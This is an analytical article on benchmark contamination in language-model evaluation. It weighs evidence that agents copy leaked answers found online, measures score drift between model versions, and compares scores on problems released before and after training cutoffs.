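- Answer leakage means that a page contains both the question and its answer. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged this. On one test set, it found 83% of the cases that human reviewers had identified, with no false alarms.

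The main experiments tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. The table compares questions where the agent was exposed to the answer with questions where the researchers detected no leakage. The accuracy figures for the exposed questions combine two groups that Wang and colleagues list separately.

| Test set | Questions | Answer exposed | Accuracy when exposed | Accuracy with no leakage |
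|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97% | 93% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 98% | 94% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 95% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 74% | 38% |
| HLE, medical part | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 21% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 89% | 74% |

Once the agent has retrieved an answer, its accuracy is not above 95% on MedXpertQA or Medbullets, although the paper's introduction says it is above 95% whatever the difficulty of the task. Its 100% accuracy on HLE is based on three questions. An agent can retrieve the right answer and still get the question wrong, for example because the website lists the multiple-choice options in a different order.

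Finding a question online without its answer did not consistently help. On MedMCQA, the agent got only 62% of such questions right. This makes it less likely that finding a page about a puzzle helps much if the page doesn't give the solution.

The comparison in the table assumes, as Wang and colleagues state, that the groups of questions are about equally difficult, but their results cast doubt on this. On MedQA, the agent scored 88% on questions with metadata leakage and 93% on questions without it. Seeing the address of a test set in the search results is unlikely to have lowered the agent's score. It is more likely that the agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across a copy of the test set.

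The researchers also tracked the agent's answer from one step to the next, which avoids comparing different questions. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when it retrieved an exposed answer and 79% of the time one step later. On MedXpertQA, the figure rose from 8% to 48%. These jumps are somewhat exaggerated because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet proposed an answer, but they are still hard to explain unless the agent copied the answers it found.

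### Why the average barely moves

An effect that is large for a few questions can almost disappear in a test's overall score:

average gain = share of questions affected × gain on each affected question

In the Perplexity tests, Sonar Pro retrieved a Hugging Face copy for 84 of HLE's 2,500 questions, or 3.4%. If the 15% fall in accuracy on those questions after blocking Hugging Face means percentage points, the site added about 0.5 points (0.034 × 15) to the overall score, or about 13 questions. A gain of that size could still change a ranking, since Han and colleagues note that only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 from o4-mini on HLE.

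The same arithmetic can be used to check Wang and colleagues' claim that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions with no leakage. But the agent saw the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so leakage added at most about 2 points, even if the agent would otherwise have missed all three.

The rest of the gap comes from questions with only metadata leakage. The agent got 18 of these 66 questions right, compared with 16 of the 77 with no leakage, a difference that could easily be chance. If the same subtraction were a valid measure of inflation, it would also mean that leakage lowered the agent's scores by 1.5 points on MedQA and by 2.9 points on MedMCQA, where a quarter of the answers were exposed.

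MedMCQA gives a more believable estimate of how much copying can add. The agent scored about 95% on the 24% of questions with an exposed answer and 85% on the rest. If the two groups are equally hard, exposure raised the overall score by about 2.4 points (0.24 × 10). The true figure may be higher, since the exposed questions were probably harder.

Leakage can also be very common and still add almost nothing. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search, but it had already scored 97% without it, so it had only three questions left to gain. (It may have seen some of the answers in training, of course.)

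A test with a single puzzle has no unaffected questions to dilute the leakage effect. Suppose that the model searches half the time, that its searches find the solution 40% of the time, and that reading the solution raises its chance of a right answer from 20% to 95%. The leakage effect is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 75, or 15 percentage points. If an update makes the model search every time and find the solution in 90% of its searches, the effect rises to about 68 points, even if nobody has posted anything new and the model is no better at logic.

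### Searching or remembering

A model that answers correctly after a search may have found the answer by searching, or it may have learned the answer in training and used the search to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an attempt to separate these cases with questions about facts too recent and obscure for the model to have learned.

The researchers started with BrowseComp, an older test of hard-to-find facts. Without any tools, the best model tested answered 44.5% of its questions correctly in at least one of four tries. The researchers then had people write 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days, such as software flaws, sports results and earthquakes. They left out major news stories, and reviewers removed any question that someone could answer from older pages.

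Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, so nearly all of their success came from looking things up. Even with search, they scored much lower than they had on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its detailed results show drops from about 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0.

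People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the new ones don't seem to be harder for people. This supports the view that memory accounts for much of the difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because recent and obscure pages may be harder to reach with the models' search tools than with the ones people use.

Another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* complicates the measurement of leakage. The researchers gave six models a tool for searching a fixed collection of documents, but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average success rate fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% with no tools. Searching without finding anything useful had led them away from answers they could have given from memory.

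If nobody had posted the solution to the logic puzzle, the model could still search, and the results might mislead it in the same way. A test with search switched off could therefore overestimate p₀ and underestimate the leakage effect. Blocking only the pages that contain the solution is closer to the definition, but it requires knowing where they all are. Search may be less likely to mislead a model on a logic puzzle than on obscure facts, since the model can check its reasoning without finding a supporting document.

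The 90-day limit in *LiveBrowseComp* is already out of date. The paper describes it as comfortably longer than the usual delay before new text reaches a model, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out within about a month of their latest training data. The questions are also on Hugging Face now, so an agent may be able to look them up too.

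## How much do scores move when no solution has leaked?

A model's chance of solving the logic puzzle can change between March and June even if nobody posts a solution. This change, p₀(June) − p(March) in the notation of the first section, depends mostly on whether somebody changed the model in between.

### One physics task, 6,930 answers

Tschisgale and Wulff measured how much scores changed for a model that was supposed to stay the same. They used a German Physics Olympiad problem about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs. The problem gives four statements about different ways of wiring the batteries and bulbs, and the model has to pick the true ones. Only the last is true. Every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, a program gave this problem to the same snapshot of GPT-4o ten times, with the same instructions and a temperature of 1. The researchers lost nine of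 these sessions to a technical fault, which left 6,930 answers.

The model earned a quarter of a point for each true statement it picked and each false one it left out. Its average was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260. That average is weaker than it looks, because picking statements by coin toss would average 0.5 and picking none would score 0.75. The researchers chose this task because the model solved it neither rarely nor nearly always, and scores on such a task vary a lot.

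Scores showed no significant trend over the three months (p = 0.303). With this many answers, a steady rise or fall of 0.03 over the whole period would probably have been detected. One would expect no trend from a frozen model. The result covers only one task and one model, and it doesn't show how scores move in products that companies keep updating.

### How far apart two sessions can be by chance

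Most people who retest a model have only a few answers from each date. On the physics task, the average score of ten answers has a standard error of 0.26/√10, or about 0.08. The difference between two such averages has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.12. If the model has not changed, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, or about 0.23 in either direction. The same model could therefore average 0.52 in one session and 0.74 in the next.

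The table gives the score gap that two sessions would exceed only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The last column is for a puzzle with no partial credit that the model solves half the time.

| Answers per session | Physics task (scores from 0 to 1) | Right-or-wrong puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 44 percentage points |
| 30 | 0.13 | 25 points |
| 100 | 0.07 | 14 points |
| 300 | 0.04 | 8 points |

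Getting three right answers out of ten in March and seven out of ten in June isn't strong evidence that anything changed.

### Does the time of day matter?

Tschisgale and Wulff also used spectral analysis to look for regular cycles. This method breaks a series of measurements into waves that repeat at different rates and calculates how strong each one is. If the model did worse every afternoon, the wave that repeats every 24 hours would stand out.

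The researchers averaged the ten answers in each session and cut the series of averages into overlapping stretches of about 22 days. They calculated the strength of each wave in every stretch and averaged the results to even out flukes. To see how strong each wave would be by chance, they shuffled the order of the sessions 1,000 times, which destroys any cycle. They counted a wave as significant if it was stronger in the real data than in 95% of the shuffled versions.

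Six waves passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, though their share for individual answers would be much smaller. Their sum moved the expected score by 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. That is a lot for a model that isn't supposed to change, but it is less than the 0.23 by which two sessions can differ through chance alone.

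Oddly, there was no significant wave at exactly 24 hours. The researchers' explanation is that the daily cycle changes over the course of the week. If one multiplies a daily wave by a weekly one, with t in days, the daily wave disappears and two others replace it:

cos(2πt) · cos(2πt/7) = ½ cos(2π · 6t/7) + ½ cos(2π · 8t/7)

The two new waves should have periods of 28 and 21 hours. The study found one at 21.0 hours and another at 30.9 hours, and Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the difference between 30.9 and 28 to the method's limited precision. But the explanation only works if the daily cycle averages to zero over the week, so that hours that are good on some days are bad on others. A daily cycle that only got weaker at weekends would still leave a wave at 24 hours.

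The cycles may also be largely due to chance. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies. Without any real cycles, each had a 5% chance of passing the test, so four or five would pass on average. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time.

The size of the variance also suggests that sampling noise could explain the apparent cycles. The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the variance in the session averages, the total variance is about 0.0069. Sampling alone would produce 0.26²/10, or 0.0068, which is almost all of it. If the cycles were real and as large as reported, the total should be around 0.0080. A small cycle is still possible, but a model that performed equally well at all hours would produce about the same data.

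Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the cycles come from server load. When many people are using a service, the company might shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model. Their study didn't test this explanation. They propose repeating the experiment with a model on a private computer, where a cycle caused by other users should disappear. They also advise spreading queries evenly over a full week, which is sensible whether or not the cycles are real.

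### The same problems weeks later

An earlier study did find a change in the same GPT-4o snapshot. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) tested it on six mechanics problems with four styles of prompt, and tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with one. They generated ten solutions for each combination of model, problem and prompt style, then decided to double the number and generated the rest about six weeks later.

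The researchers made 30 comparisons between the two dates. Six were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. All six involved GPT-4o, and four came from a single problem about rockets and satellites. Scores on that problem changed significantly under every style of prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. None of the six comparisons for o1-preview, which the researchers used through the ChatGPT website, was significant.

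Tschisgale and colleagues think OpenAI probably made undocumented changes to the software around the model. Leakage between the two dates can't be the reason, because the snapshot's weights didn't change. In any case, the rocket problem and its solution were public before the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could have seen them before either test.

Grading could also explain the difference between the two batches. People scored these solutions by hand, and on a sample of solutions to the rocket problem, two graders' scores differed by an average of 12% of the maximum before they discussed them. If the main grader marked the two batches at different times, a small change in grading standards could look like a change in the model. The battery task, which was scored automatically, showed no trend over a period twice as long, but it was also much simpler.

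A newer model was very stable over a similar period, on a different kind of question. Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 54 questions about which software a business should buy, three times in each round, from September 22 to November 13, 2026, and recorded whether each answer named certain brands. When all three answers in one round named a brand, or none did, the same was true in a later round 94.5% to 97.5% of the time. A brand never went from all three answers to none, or from none to all three. Changes were concentrated in brands that the model had named only some of the time. ClickUp, for example, appeared in 69% of the answers about project management in October and 59% in November.

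Naming brands isn't a reasoning task, and Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, a vendor in this field. But the result suggests that it is useful to distinguish problems on which a model is consistent from those on which it wavers. If the model fails the logic puzzle ten times out of ten in March, its chance of success is very probably below 26%, and ten successes in June would be hard to explain by luck.

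Żatuchin also tested how well past answers predicted new ones, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). Forecasts based on the Pro model's September answers scored 0.026 after eight hours and 0.033 after 52 days. Switching to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model from the same company, made more difference than waiting seven weeks. The same forecasts scored 0.079 on its answers, even though he collected those within hours.

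### When GPT-4 stopped recognizing primes

In the best-known example of scores changing between versions of a model, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They told each snapshot to think step by step and asked it whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Changes this large on 1,000 questions aren't sampling error.

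These results don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. The March version wrote out its steps, using 638 characters on average. The June version didn't follow the instruction to think step by step and usually just answered "No", averaging about four characters. It called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime). When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy dropped only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Most of the fall on the original test therefore came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning.

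GPT-4's score also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, when it had to count the "happy numbers" in a given range, and it again stopped showing its steps. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

Soon after the study appeared, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that it had found a change in behavior but no loss of capability. A model can have an ability and not use it in response to a particular prompt. They wrote that models at the time got their capabilities from pretraining, which took months for the largest models, while companies regularly adjusted their behavior through cheaper fine-tuning.

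Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On this evidence, all four versions were equally bad at the task and only their usual answer had changed.

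The 84.0% comes from a later revision, to which Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50% on that set, so the March version did more than that. But the two sets of composite numbers weren't equally hard. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. A model that spotted the easy factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on the revised test and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's, which fits both results.

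Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the March version often listed all the possible factors of a number and then ruled them all out without doing any division. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its answers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, though they give one case in which it wrongly ruled out 3 as a factor of 4,323.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts, and they never claimed that the models had become worse overall. Their coauthor James Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was improving. ChatLog, an earlier project the study mentions, monitored ChatGPT on common tests and found mostly shifts of less than 5%, so the change on prime numbers is probably an extreme case.

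GPT-3.5's improvement is at least as relevant to retesting a model on a puzzle as GPT-4's decline. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before working through the steps. Sometimes the steps then led to the right conclusion, but the initial wrong answer was the one that counted. By June, it was reasoning first and answering at the end. A similar update could let a model solve a logic puzzle it had previously failed, without a leaked solution and arguably without better reasoning.

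Scoring rules can also change scores. Chen and colleagues tested whether the models' code ran exactly as written. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the newer GPT-4 lost points because it added text around the code, and the test never checked whether the code itself was correct.

Changes in capability are harder to tell apart from changes in behavior now than in 2023. Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to make models better at mathematics and coding, so an update without new pretraining can add real ability. A tester can still check for a change in behavior, for example by asking both versions to write out their steps and confirming that they did.

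### A year between tests

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management research articles was true, repeating each question ten times in identical words. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, using GPT-3.5, and 80% of the time in mid-2025, using GPT-5 mini. The gain is small but statistically significant (p < 0.001).

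Even 80% is less impressive than it seems. In 2025, ChatGPT was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported, so it could score 80% overall only if at least 76% of the hypotheses in the set were supported. A program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%, about the same as GPT-3.5. Cicek and colleagues' correction for guessing, which reduces 80% to 60%, is too generous because it assumes that a guesser would score 50%.

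In 2025, ChatGPT was right on all ten tries for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong on all ten for 13.9%. It was right four to nine times for only 9.2%. Scores for individual hypotheses were strongly correlated between the two years (0.77), so the newer model tended to fail on the same hypotheses as the older one.

The study can't separate leakage from better reasoning, because the model changed between the tests and the hypotheses came from open-access articles published since 2021, so the answers were public. But the newer model scored only 3.5 points higher, so if leakage did help, it didn't help much, unless some other change lowered the score at the same time.

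The study didn't compare the best models of either year, since GPT-3.5 was already old in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini is a small model. Predicting the results of marketing research is also an odd test of reasoning, because a careful thinker may not be able to do it well without the data. For both reasons, the study doesn't show that models improve by only a few points a year.

### How quickly better models arrive

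Progress has been much faster on tasks whose answers a program can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models a large set of mostly software tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

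What this means for a single failed problem depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that the odds of success halve each time the length of the task doubles. A model then has odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, on a task four times as long as its horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the chances for the best model available would go up as follows:

| Months later | Horizon compared with the start | Chance of success |
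|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 20% |
| 3 | 1.7× | 30% |
| 6 | 2.8× | 41% |
| 12 | 8× | 67% |

In this example, the best model usually fails a problem today, but its successor usually solves it within a year, even though no solution has leaked. A rise in the score from 20% to 50% would take eight months. The same rise in three months would be faster than this trend, but it would not prove leakage, because individual problems can differ greatly from the average.

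The rate of doubling seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redid the calculation allowing for errors in METR's human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate matters more here. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the rate.

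Unlike a software task, a logic puzzle may be hard because of a trap that takes a person seconds to notice, so METR's measure of length doesn't really apply. But a program can check the puzzle's answer, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked this way. Models did much worse on METR's tests of judgment, according to Newsroom America. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A problem that needs that kind of judgment could stay unsolved for longer, and a sudden success on it would be more surprising.

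The trend is also an average over many models. The user of a single product sees no improvement for weeks, then a jump when the company replaces the model. If the new model is six months of progress ahead of the old one, the chance of success in the example above rises from 20% to 41% at once. A solution posted the week before would look like the cause, even if the new model had never seen it.

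## Do models do better on problems whose solutions have been public longer?

Usually nobody tested a model on a problem before its solution came out, so there is no earlier score to compare with. Researchers often instead compare one model's scores on problems released before and after its training cutoff. The model could have seen solutions to the older problems in training but, if the reported cutoff is accurate, not to the newer ones.

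This takes only one round of testing. The catch is that the older and newer problems are different problems. With search off, the gap between the two scores is

score(old) − score(new) = L(old) + [p₀(old) − p₀(new)]

Here L(old) is the average leakage effect on the older problems, and p₀ is the chance of a correct answer if nobody had published a solution. The term in brackets is the difference in difficulty for this model. It can be positive or negative, and it can be larger than the leakage effect. We can't distinguish the difference in difficulty from the leakage effect using dates alone.

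### Newer problems can simply be harder

Collections of problems often get harder over time, as writers use up the simple ideas and regular solvers improve. Older exercises on the programming site Codewars, for example, are easier for people too, so a model could do better on them without having seen the answers.

Longer problems can have the same effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, used programs that solve problems from LeetCode, a site for programming interview practice, and asked models for an input that would make a program follow a given path through its code. On paths with fewer than 10 branch points, three strong ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Beyond 30 branch points, the ordinary models got fewer than 40% right. Beyond 50, even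 the reasoning models were mostly below 40%.

If the newer programs in a collection are longer, every model will tend to score lower on them, even a model whose cutoff is later than the newest program. Testing a model with a later cutoff on the same older and newer problems can help check for this. If its score drops at the same point, the cause is probably that the newer problems are harder.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

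In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, the engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed this up on a much larger scale.

Researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Anyone can read contestants' solutions on the site after a contest. The models had to write programs, and each problem's score was the share of test cases the program passed.

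The researchers also used Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. The puzzles have no official public solutions, but users have posted answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The models had to give the answer, usually a single number, without writing a program. They solved some of the 765 older puzzles but none of the 72 newer ones.

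Roberts and colleagues didn't rely on this drop. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub projects, and tested whether models did better on the problems with more mentions. Their regression for the older problems, and separately for the newer ones, was

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ · difficulty + β₂ · log(GitHub mentions)

Here p is the chance of passing a test case, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. Difficulty comes from each site's own ratings. The odds ratio, e^β₂, is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when the log of the number of mentions goes up by one. A ratio of 1 means no link between mentions and passing. The table gives the ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

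| Problems | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| Codeforces | GPT-3.5 | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Project Euler | GPT-4 | 1.478 (1.131 to 1.949) | no puzzle solved |
| Project Euler | GPT-3.5 | 1.277 (0.961 to 1.716) | no puzzle solved |

On Codeforces, the link between mentions and GPT-4's success is clear but small for problems published before the cutoff, and absent for later ones. If the logarithm is natural, the odds of solving a problem with 100 mentions are about 22% higher than for a problem with one mention, which would raise a 20% chance to 23%. On Project Euler, the same difference in mentions would multiply the odds by six and raise a 20% chance to 60%. The stronger link makes sense because a Project Euler answer is a single number, which a model can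 recall much more easily than the whole program Codeforces requires.

The other results are weaker. For GPT-3.5 on Codeforces, the difference between 1.025 and 1.014 could easily be due to chance. On Project Euler, the link between a puzzle's popularity and GPT-3.5's success isn't statistically significant even before the cutoff. The lack of a link on newer Project Euler puzzles isn't evidence either way, because a model that solves none of them can't do better on the popular ones.

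### Why the GitHub link is better evidence than the drop

Among older problems with the same difficulty rating, GPT-4 did better on those with more copies online. If newer problems are harder, scores would fall after the training cutoff even without leakage, but that wouldn't explain this difference.

For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the link between published solutions and better answers appears for problems from before September 2021 but not for newer ones. Leakage would produce this pattern, because published solutions can help a model only if they were in its training data. The link could also arise if programmers prefer to post solutions to problems that are easier than their rating or that use familiar methods, since a model might do well on those without having seen them. But programmers presumably kept the same habits after September 2021, so this would produce the link for newer problems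 as well.

When the researchers counted mentions in July 2023, the newest problems had been public for only weeks or months, so there may have been less variation to use in the regression. The count also includes copies of older problems posted after the cutoff. These couldn't have helped the models, so including them probably makes the link look weaker than it was.

A more serious problem is that the confidence intervals for Codeforces are too narrow. The regression treats every test case as independent evidence, and some problems have more than 500. But a program with a wrong method fails most of its tests together, so 500 results on one problem contain much less information than 500 results on different problems. Roberts and colleagues also ran the regression using only the far smaller set of sample tests printed with each problem. The ratios for GPT-4 were almost the same, at 1.044 before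 the cutoff and 0.998 after it, and the difference between them was still a little over two standard errors. So the pattern is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table.

In another test, they gave the models only a problem's number and asked for its title. The models did no better on problems with more mentions, which does not support leakage. But perhaps a model can learn a solution without learning which number goes with which title.

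### How much of the drop does the link explain?

The regression results also allow a rough estimate of the drop at equal difficulty. They make sense only if difficulty entered as the natural logarithm of the Codeforces rating, which is 800 for the easiest problems. On that assumption, and for problems with one GitHub mention, GPT-4 would pass these shares of the tests:

| Codeforces rating | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
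|---|---|---|
| 800 | 71% | 47% |
| 2000 | 20% | 17% |

On the easiest problems, the drop is 24 percentage points. GitHub mentions explain very little of it, since 100 mentions would raise the 71% only to about 75%.

The rest of the drop could also be leakage. Codeforces publishes solutions to its own contest problems, so even a problem that few people copied to GitHub may have had many solutions online. Easy problems also have short solutions, which are easier to memorize. But newer easy problems might rely on tricks that people spot quickly and GPT-4 missed, and difficulty ratings based on human performance wouldn't reflect this. Given Horace He's result, leakage seems the more likely explanation for most of the drop, but only the link between GitHub copies and GPT-4's success is hard to explain another way.

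### The same tasks in four languages

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to give a model the same tasks in several programming languages. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perish or Flourish?* with 721 LeetCode tasks from 2021 to 2025. To check for leakage, they divided the tasks into six periods by release date and looked at GPT-4o's success rate in each.

In Java, the model solved 52.0% of tasks from before its training cutoff but only 32.8% of those published after it. Its success rate in Scala dropped too, to 21.6% from 35.8%, but the rates in OCaml and Haskell stayed about the same. If the newer tasks were just harder, the rate should have fallen in all four languages. Leakage explains this better, because LeetCode provides no starting templates for OCaml or Haskell, so its users have had little reason to post solutions in those languages. The model would have to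 be benefiting more from leaked code than from leaked ideas, though, since it could also have used a method learned from a Java solution in OCaml.

GPT-4o solved 36.2% of all the tasks in OCaml, against 38.8% in Scala. Lang and colleagues describe the accuracy in OCaml and Haskell as low and attribute this to a lack of training data, but the OCaml score wasn't especially low. It had almost as much room to fall as the Scala score, which helps the case for leakage.

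But the overall Scala rate of 38.8% can't be the average of 35.8% before the cutoff and 21.6% after it. The two lower figures probably come from individual periods, in which case GPT-4o must have done better in some other period. If each period had about 120 tasks, the drop in Java is about three standard errors and the drop in Scala about two and a half. These drops are weaker evidence if the researchers picked the periods after seeing the results. GPT-4o also tried each task only once per language, and the paper doesn't give the mix of easy and hard tasks in each period.

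The comparison between languages is well designed, and its result suggests leakage. The evidence would be much more convincing if it included scores for all six periods and results from a second model with a later training cutoff.

### Competition proofs

The evidence from mathematical proofs is weaker. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had three models each write one proof per problem for 145 problems from six competitions, held between 2022 and 2025. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. All three models averaged lower on problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, and one of the drops looks large.

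Part of the gap comes from differences in the mix of competitions. Models did best on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's newer problems include none from it. To remove this effect, the last column of the table shows the average of the drops within each competition, weighted by the number of newer problems.

| Model | Cutoff | Older problems | Newer problems | Drop in points | Drop within competitions |
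|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | June 2024 | 92, average 3.02 | 53, average 2.59 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 116, average 2.73 | 29, average 1.72 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 98, average 1.95 | 47, average 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Ma and colleagues call Gemini's drop significant, but they report no statistical test, so they seem to mean that it is large. More than half of the drop within competitions comes from six problems in the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini averaged 1.00 on them, compared with 3.12 on the same competition's older problems. Without that competition, Gemini's drop is 0.43 points.

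Those six problems don't seem to have been unusually hard for models in general. o3 averaged 5.17 on them, compared with 3.71 on the older ones, even though they came out after its cutoff too. With only one attempt per problem, it's impossible to tell whether Gemini scored low because it lacked leaked solutions or because it happened to have six bad attempts.

The different cutoffs also allow a comparison between models. The 2024 Putnam and the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took place after the cutoffs of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 but before Gemini's. If leakage were important, the average scores of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 should have fallen more than Gemini's between the 18 problems from 2023 and the 18 from 2024. Gemini's average fell by 0.2 points, o3's fell by 0.5 and DeepSeek-R1's rose by 0.5.

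This is what one would expect from noise, but the test is weak. The Putnam takes place in December, so its 2024 solutions had only a few weeks to get into Gemini's training data. These results neither establish nor rule out leakage on competition proofs.

### When there is no sudden drop

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a sudden drop in scores and didn't find one. Their benchmark, *InteractBench*, has 322 programming problems from Codeforces and other contests. In each problem, the program must get information from a judge through a limited number of queries. The researchers plotted scores by date for six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all six curves changed gradually.

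Their method would hide many sudden drops, however. For each year, they averaged the scores on all problems from that year onward, so a single point on the curve can cover several years. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from every year up to 2022 and 30% from every year after that, with the same number of problems each year from 2016 to 2025. The curve would look like this:

| Problems from this year onward | Average success rate |
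|---|---|
| 2016 | 51% |
| 2020 | 45% |
| 2021 | 42% |
| 2022 | 37.5% |
| 2023 and every later year | 30% |

The real drop is 30 points in one year, but the curve never falls by more than 7.5 points from one year to the next. Plotting each year separately would show the full drop in the year it happened.

A drop in the last year or two would be easier to see, and that is where it should appear for models with recent cutoffs. Gemini 3 Pro's web data runs to January 2025, for example, so only the newest problems could be free of leakage. But the last points on the curve are the least reliable because they cover fewer problems, and the curves don't mark the models' cutoffs. The result rules out only a very large drop at the end, and a modest leakage effect could easily be missed.

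A gradual decline in scores on newer problems wouldn't prove that those problems are harder, because leakage could also produce it: older solutions have had more time to spread. If the newer problems are easier, scores could stay flat despite leakage.

### Questions from a private bank

Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the questions private. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) tested nearly 60 models over 30 months using questions from a private bank, and reported signs of leakage that fixed public tests don't reveal.

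If the bank stays private, there is no leakage effect, as with *First Proof*. A rise in scores then shows how much models improve without published solutions, apart from chance and differences between the questions drawn. A comparison of older and newer problems can't show this.

Measuring leakage on a public test requires comparing public and private questions. A model that does much better on the public ones may have seen the answers, but those questions may also be easier, so one model's gap is weak evidence of leakage. The evidence is stronger if two models do equally well on the private questions and one does much better on the public ones, because both answered the same questions. Even then, the better model might just be stronger in the subjects or formats that the public test favors.

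Testing models on a private question bank also makes it less private, because a company that keeps its users' prompts could have people or other models solve the questions and then train on the solutions. Drawing different questions each time reduces this risk, since training on one round's questions would help only with those that come up again.

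## What happened to scores on problems that became widely known?

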